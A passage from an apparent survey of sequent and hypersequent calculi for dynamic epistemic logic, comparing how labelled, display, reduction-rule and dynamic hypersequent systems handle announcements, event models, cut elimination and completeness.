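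⊢ □_A ◇_A p, □_A ¬p and p, □_A ¬p ⊢

and then cut □_A ¬p. The cut formula is part of the conclusion, so the search does not have to guess it. Liu and Sano show that cuts in their S5 calculi can always be restricted to a similar, somewhat larger set of formulas.

The example is not valid in K45. In the secret reading of the letter, "Anne knows p" is true at the actual world, but Bob rules it out at every world he considers possible. K45 also suits event models better than KD45, since product update can destroy seriality. A calculus over K45 can therefore handle secrets and lies, which S5 excludes.

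*Dynamic Hypersequents for Public Announcement Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2025) describes two other calculi with reduction-style rules, both for public announcements alone. One uses labels and has only a weak form of the property that every formula in a proof is part of its conclusion. The other has no labels, and its cut elimination theorem is also only partial.

### A row for each world, a column for each update

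A hypersequent is a list of sequents separated by vertical bars. In S5 with one agent, all the worlds that matter are possible from one another, so we can give each world its own sequent without recording links between them. The valid sequent p ⊢ □◇p, which needed a cut before, now has a proof without one. We add a second world and prove ◇p there by assuming □¬p and deriving a contradiction. If □¬p is true at the second world, then ¬p is true at the first, which contradicts our assumption that p is true there.

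Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi extend hypersequents to public announcements. They picture the updates of a model as a table with a row for each world and a column for each sequence of announcements. A cell is empty if the announcements eliminate its world. A dynamic hypersequent is this table written on one line, with a sequent for each cell it uses.

Rules can move information between the columns of a row. We can use them to prove [p!]□p in five steps, working backwards:

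1. Assume p at the first world, and aim to prove □p in its column for p!.
2. Add a second world in that column, and aim to prove p there.
3. Since the second world exists after the announcement, add its cell before the announcement. This rule is called New.
4. Since the second world survived the announcement, p was true there beforehand. This rule is called Recall.
5. Since announcements do not change facts, it is enough to prove p at the second world before the announcement, where we already have it.

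Using □m after an announcement n! takes more care. Suppose □m is true in the first world's column for n!, and we want to apply it to a second world that has no cell for n! yet. Either n is false at the second world, so the announcement removes it, or m is true there after n!. The rule has one premise for each case. After k announcements there are k + 1 cases, because any one of them could remove the world, or it could survive them all.

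Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi prove completeness and cut elimination for their calculus for public announcements. All its logical rules are invertible, so a proof search never has to undo a logical step. As far as they know, no other calculus for public announcements combines these properties with admissible structural rules.

### Several agents and any S5 event

In September 2026, Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi generalised the method to several agents and event models. One list of worlds is not enough for several agents, so the calculus groups the worlds that each agent cannot tell apart into cells. Each world has indices that show which cells it belongs to. For example, 1A marks a world in Anne's first cell, and 2B marks one in Bob's second. These indices do not change after an event, because agents do not forget.

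The calculus similarly keeps an event store, a list of expressions such as q ~_A x, which means that Anne cannot tell q from x. Here x is a variable for an arbitrary event. One variable can replace all the events that an agent considers possible, whereas the display calculus has a separate premise for each one.

The following derivation shows that if Anne knows a basic fact p, she still knows it after any event q. Each row replaces the goal above it with a simpler one, and the last row is an axiom because p is on both sides of ⊢ in the second world.

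| Step | First world | First world after q | Second world | Second world after x | Rule used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □_A p ⊢ [q]□_A p | | | | goal |
| 2 | pre(q), □_A p ⊢ | ⊢ □_A p | | | [q] right |
| 3 | pre(q), □_A p ⊢ | ⊢ | | ⊢ p | □_A right |
| 4 | pre(q), □_A p ⊢ | ⊢ | ⊢ | ⊢ p | New |
| 5 | pre(q), □_A p ⊢ | ⊢ | ⊢ p | ⊢ p | facts do not change |
| 6 | pre(q), □_A p ⊢ | ⊢ | p ⊢ p | ⊢ p | □_A left |

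Step 3 puts both worlds in one of Anne's cells and adds q ~_A x to the store. Step 6 uses what Anne knew before q, so it can move p to the second world without using the store.

The proof that cut is admissible relies on a measure of complexity that counts events as well as formulas. Suppose we cut [q]m just after introducing it on both sides. We can instead cut m in the column for q and then cut pre(q) in the column before it. The precondition pre(q) can be longer than m, but the measure already counts it as part of q. Weakening, contraction and a rule that merges two worlds in the same cell are also admissible.

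The completeness theorem has a gap. Consider the suspected reading of the letter, with q as the event in which Anne reads "p". She knows p afterwards, so [q]□_A p is valid. Working backwards as in the table, we reach a second world after x, where we have to prove p. Recall gives us pre(x) at that world before the event, which leaves

pre(x) ⊢ p.

Anne can tell q from every other event, so x can only be q, whose precondition is p. But the calculus has no rule that replaces x by the events it can stand for, so the proof search stops.

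There is no other way to prove it. The rules are the same for every agent, and a proof that starts with an empty store never uses the links in the event model. If there were a proof of [q]□_A p, we could replace Anne by Bob throughout and get a proof of [q]□_B p. But [q]□_B p is invalid, since Bob still considers it possible that the letter says "not p", and the calculus is sound, so it cannot prove an invalid formula. By the same argument, the calculus cannot prove that agents know p after a public announcement of p, although the 2025 calculus can.

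Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi's completeness proof derives a version of the knowledge axiom with a conjunction over a variable x, but the axiom itself has a conjunction over the actual events of the model. We could derive the axiom itself by adding a rule that splits a proof into one case for each event x can stand for, and by letting the rules for belief use the links in the event model. The proof of cut admissibility would then have to cover these additions.

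Their calculus is also limited to S5 event models, so it covers the suspected reading but not the secret one.

The table compares the sequent calculi for event models, together with the 2025 calculus for announcements.

| Calculus | How it represents other worlds and events | Base logic | Actions covered | Cut elimination | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura, Ono and Sano (2020) | labels | K | event models | yes | yes |
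| D.EAK | structural connectives | K | event models | yes, case by case | yes |
| D′.EAK | structural connectives | K, classical or intuitionistic | event models | yes, by a general theorem | yes, with preconditions as constants |
| Liu and Sano (2026), first version | reduction rules | K45 | announcements and event models | yes | yes |
| Liu and Sano (2026), second version | reduction rules | S5 | announcements and event models | no, but restricted cuts are enough | yes |
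| Dynamic hypersequents (2025) | rows and columns | S5, one agent | public announcements | yes | yes |
| Dynamic hypersequents (2026) | rows, columns, indices and event store | S5, several agents | S5 event models | yes | needs an additional rule |

### Do labels import the semantics?

The main objection to labels comes from proof-theoretic semantics, the view that rules of inference can give logical words their meaning. Gerhard Gentzen, who invented the sequent calculus, suggested that the rules for introducing a symbol serve as its definition. On this view, a rule for □_A should explain belief by showing how we reason with it. But with the labelled rule, we prove □_A m by proving m at any world Anne considers possible, which repeats the possible-worlds definition. Frittella and colleagues conclude that such rules make no independent contribution to the meaning of the connectives. They add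 that the tableau rule for ignorance assumes that □_A and ◇_A are interdefinable, so it would need to change if the underlying logic were not classical.

Frittella and colleagues also acknowledge that labels give a calculus "remarkable extra power". We can derive the knowledge axiom from the labelled rules, although no single rule mentions both belief and announcements. A reduction rule for [q]□_A m, by contrast, has to include the interaction between the two. Labelled rules therefore do well on one of Frittella and colleagues' own tests, that the rule for a connective should not mention any other connective. With labels, a failed search also leaves a list of worlds and links from which we can often read off a countermodel, and we can add a condition such as reflexivity as one more rule about links. Anyone content to take the meaning of "belief" from possible-worlds models has little reason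 to give up labels.

Some calculi without labels also fall short of what the critics want. Frittella and colleagues review label-free calculi in which m, m′ ⊢ m″ means that if m is true and an event described by m′ happens, then m″ is true afterwards. A single rule in these calculi can introduce several connectives at once, so the rules do not explain any connective separately.

It is also debatable how far the newer calculi avoid semantic notions. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi present theirs as free of labels and relational atoms, but an index such as 1A records which worlds Anne cannot tell apart, and q ~_A x states a relation between events. The best argument for their claim is that every hypersequent translates into a formula of the logic. Partly to make this translation work, they require that the indices connect all the worlds and that cycles occur only within a single cell. Labelled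 sequents do not in general have such a translation, so the new calculi do differ from labelled ones in how they treat worlds. They differ less in how they treat events, because the repair described above would bring the event model's links into the proof.

The rules of display calculi contain no worlds, but they use operators that the original language lacks, and their soundness proof relies on a universal model.

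### Do reduction rules capture change?

Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi want a proof to show how an event transforms a model. Reduction rules translate a statement about the future into one about the present, so the updated model never appears in the proof. But in the hypersequent proof of [p!]□p, we can follow a world from one column to the next and see why Anne learns p.

One argument for reduction rules is that the translation loses nothing when the language lacks common knowledge. The knowledge axiom is also a substantial claim about change, since it lets us predict Anne's later beliefs from her present ones. Even the completeness proofs for D′.EAK and the dynamic hypersequents work by deriving the reduction axioms. A calculus with reduction rules needs no new kind of sequent, so it is easier to combine with existing methods for epistemic logic.

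The stronger arguments against reduction rules are practical. Formulas can grow exponentially as the rules remove actions, and common knowledge has no reduction axiom unless we enrich the static language. A calculus that represents updated worlds directly does not need such axioms, but Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi have not yet extended their calculus to common knowledge.
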